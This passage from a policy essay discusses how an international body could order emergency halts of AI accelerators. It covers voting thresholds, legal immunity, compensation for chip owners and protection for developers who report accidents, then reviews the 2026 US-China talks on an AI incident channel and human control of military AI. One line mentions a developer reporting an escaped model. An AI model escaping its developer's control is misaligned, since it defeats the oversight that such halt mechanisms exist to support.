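WHO's rules avoid both problems. Its emergency recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and no government has a veto. A halt body would need much shorter periods. It could let the director order a 24-hour halt, as with the provisional halts discussed earlier, and then require six votes for each further week and seven after a month. Rising thresholds would fit the calculation above, in which a longer halt needs better evidence. They would also help a host that waits, since support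 for a halt usually weakens over time. Members could reduce that problem by agreeing at the start on a condition for lifting the halt, such as an inspection of the model. A host that refused the inspection then couldn't end the halt by waiting.

A company whose chips were halted for no good reason would probably have nobody to sue, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the outbreak killed thousands. Victims sued the UN in New York, but an American appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune.

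The arms treaties hold the accuser responsible instead, but only for bad faith. If a government abuses its right to demand a challenge inspection, the chemical weapons council considers whether that government should pay some of the cost. The test-ban treaty's council could also suspend an abuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Excusing honest mistakes seems right for halts too, since a government that faced a large bill for every mistake would keep quiet about weak warnings, which can be enough to justify the cheapest halts.

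The chips' owner would still have lost money, which the members could repay from a common fund. Rent for 30,000 chips for a day would be about $2.2 million, which nine governments could easily afford, but rent for a million chips for a month would be about $2.2 billion. A fund would also give the members a financial reason to keep halts narrow.

Developers who report their own accidents need similar protection. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. Some researchers warned that this would discourage the next country from reporting. A company that expected to lose all its accelerators for reporting one escaped model would have the same reason to stay silent. The treaty could promise to halt only the affected cluster when a developer reports its own accident.

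### What the United States and China have agreed

Any halt body would need the US and China, the two countries that lead in AI. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal didn't include chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks.

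Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the plan days later, during Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes similar texts published by the two governments. Both governments promise a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next round in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The quoted passages don't mention stopping chips or models, or define what counts as an incident.

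On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would move forward when the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month. He expected the governments to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could eventually make it easier for members of a halt body to judge a warning, if they tested models in the same way.

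Bessent said that at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements left this out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's words could cover an emergency halt, but nothing suggests that he meant one.

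The two governments' other policies point away from shared control of chips. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The more China succeeds at this, the less of its computing a halt mechanism in American chips would cover. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, and an international body with the power to stop American accelerators would be an extreme example of such regulation.

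The US and Chinese armed forces are also talking. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December. An agreement on preventing military accidents was making slow progress. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the AI incident channel was working.

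If it does open, the channel could make a halt by one country less dangerous, even without a treaty. Suppose the United States used a halt key on a model of chip that Chinese hospitals also used. Chinese officials might mistake the sudden shutdown for a cyberattack. A call over the channel could tell them what had happened and when the chips would restart. The agreement gives neither side a vote on the halt or a right to see the evidence for it, so Chinese officials would have to take the caller's word.
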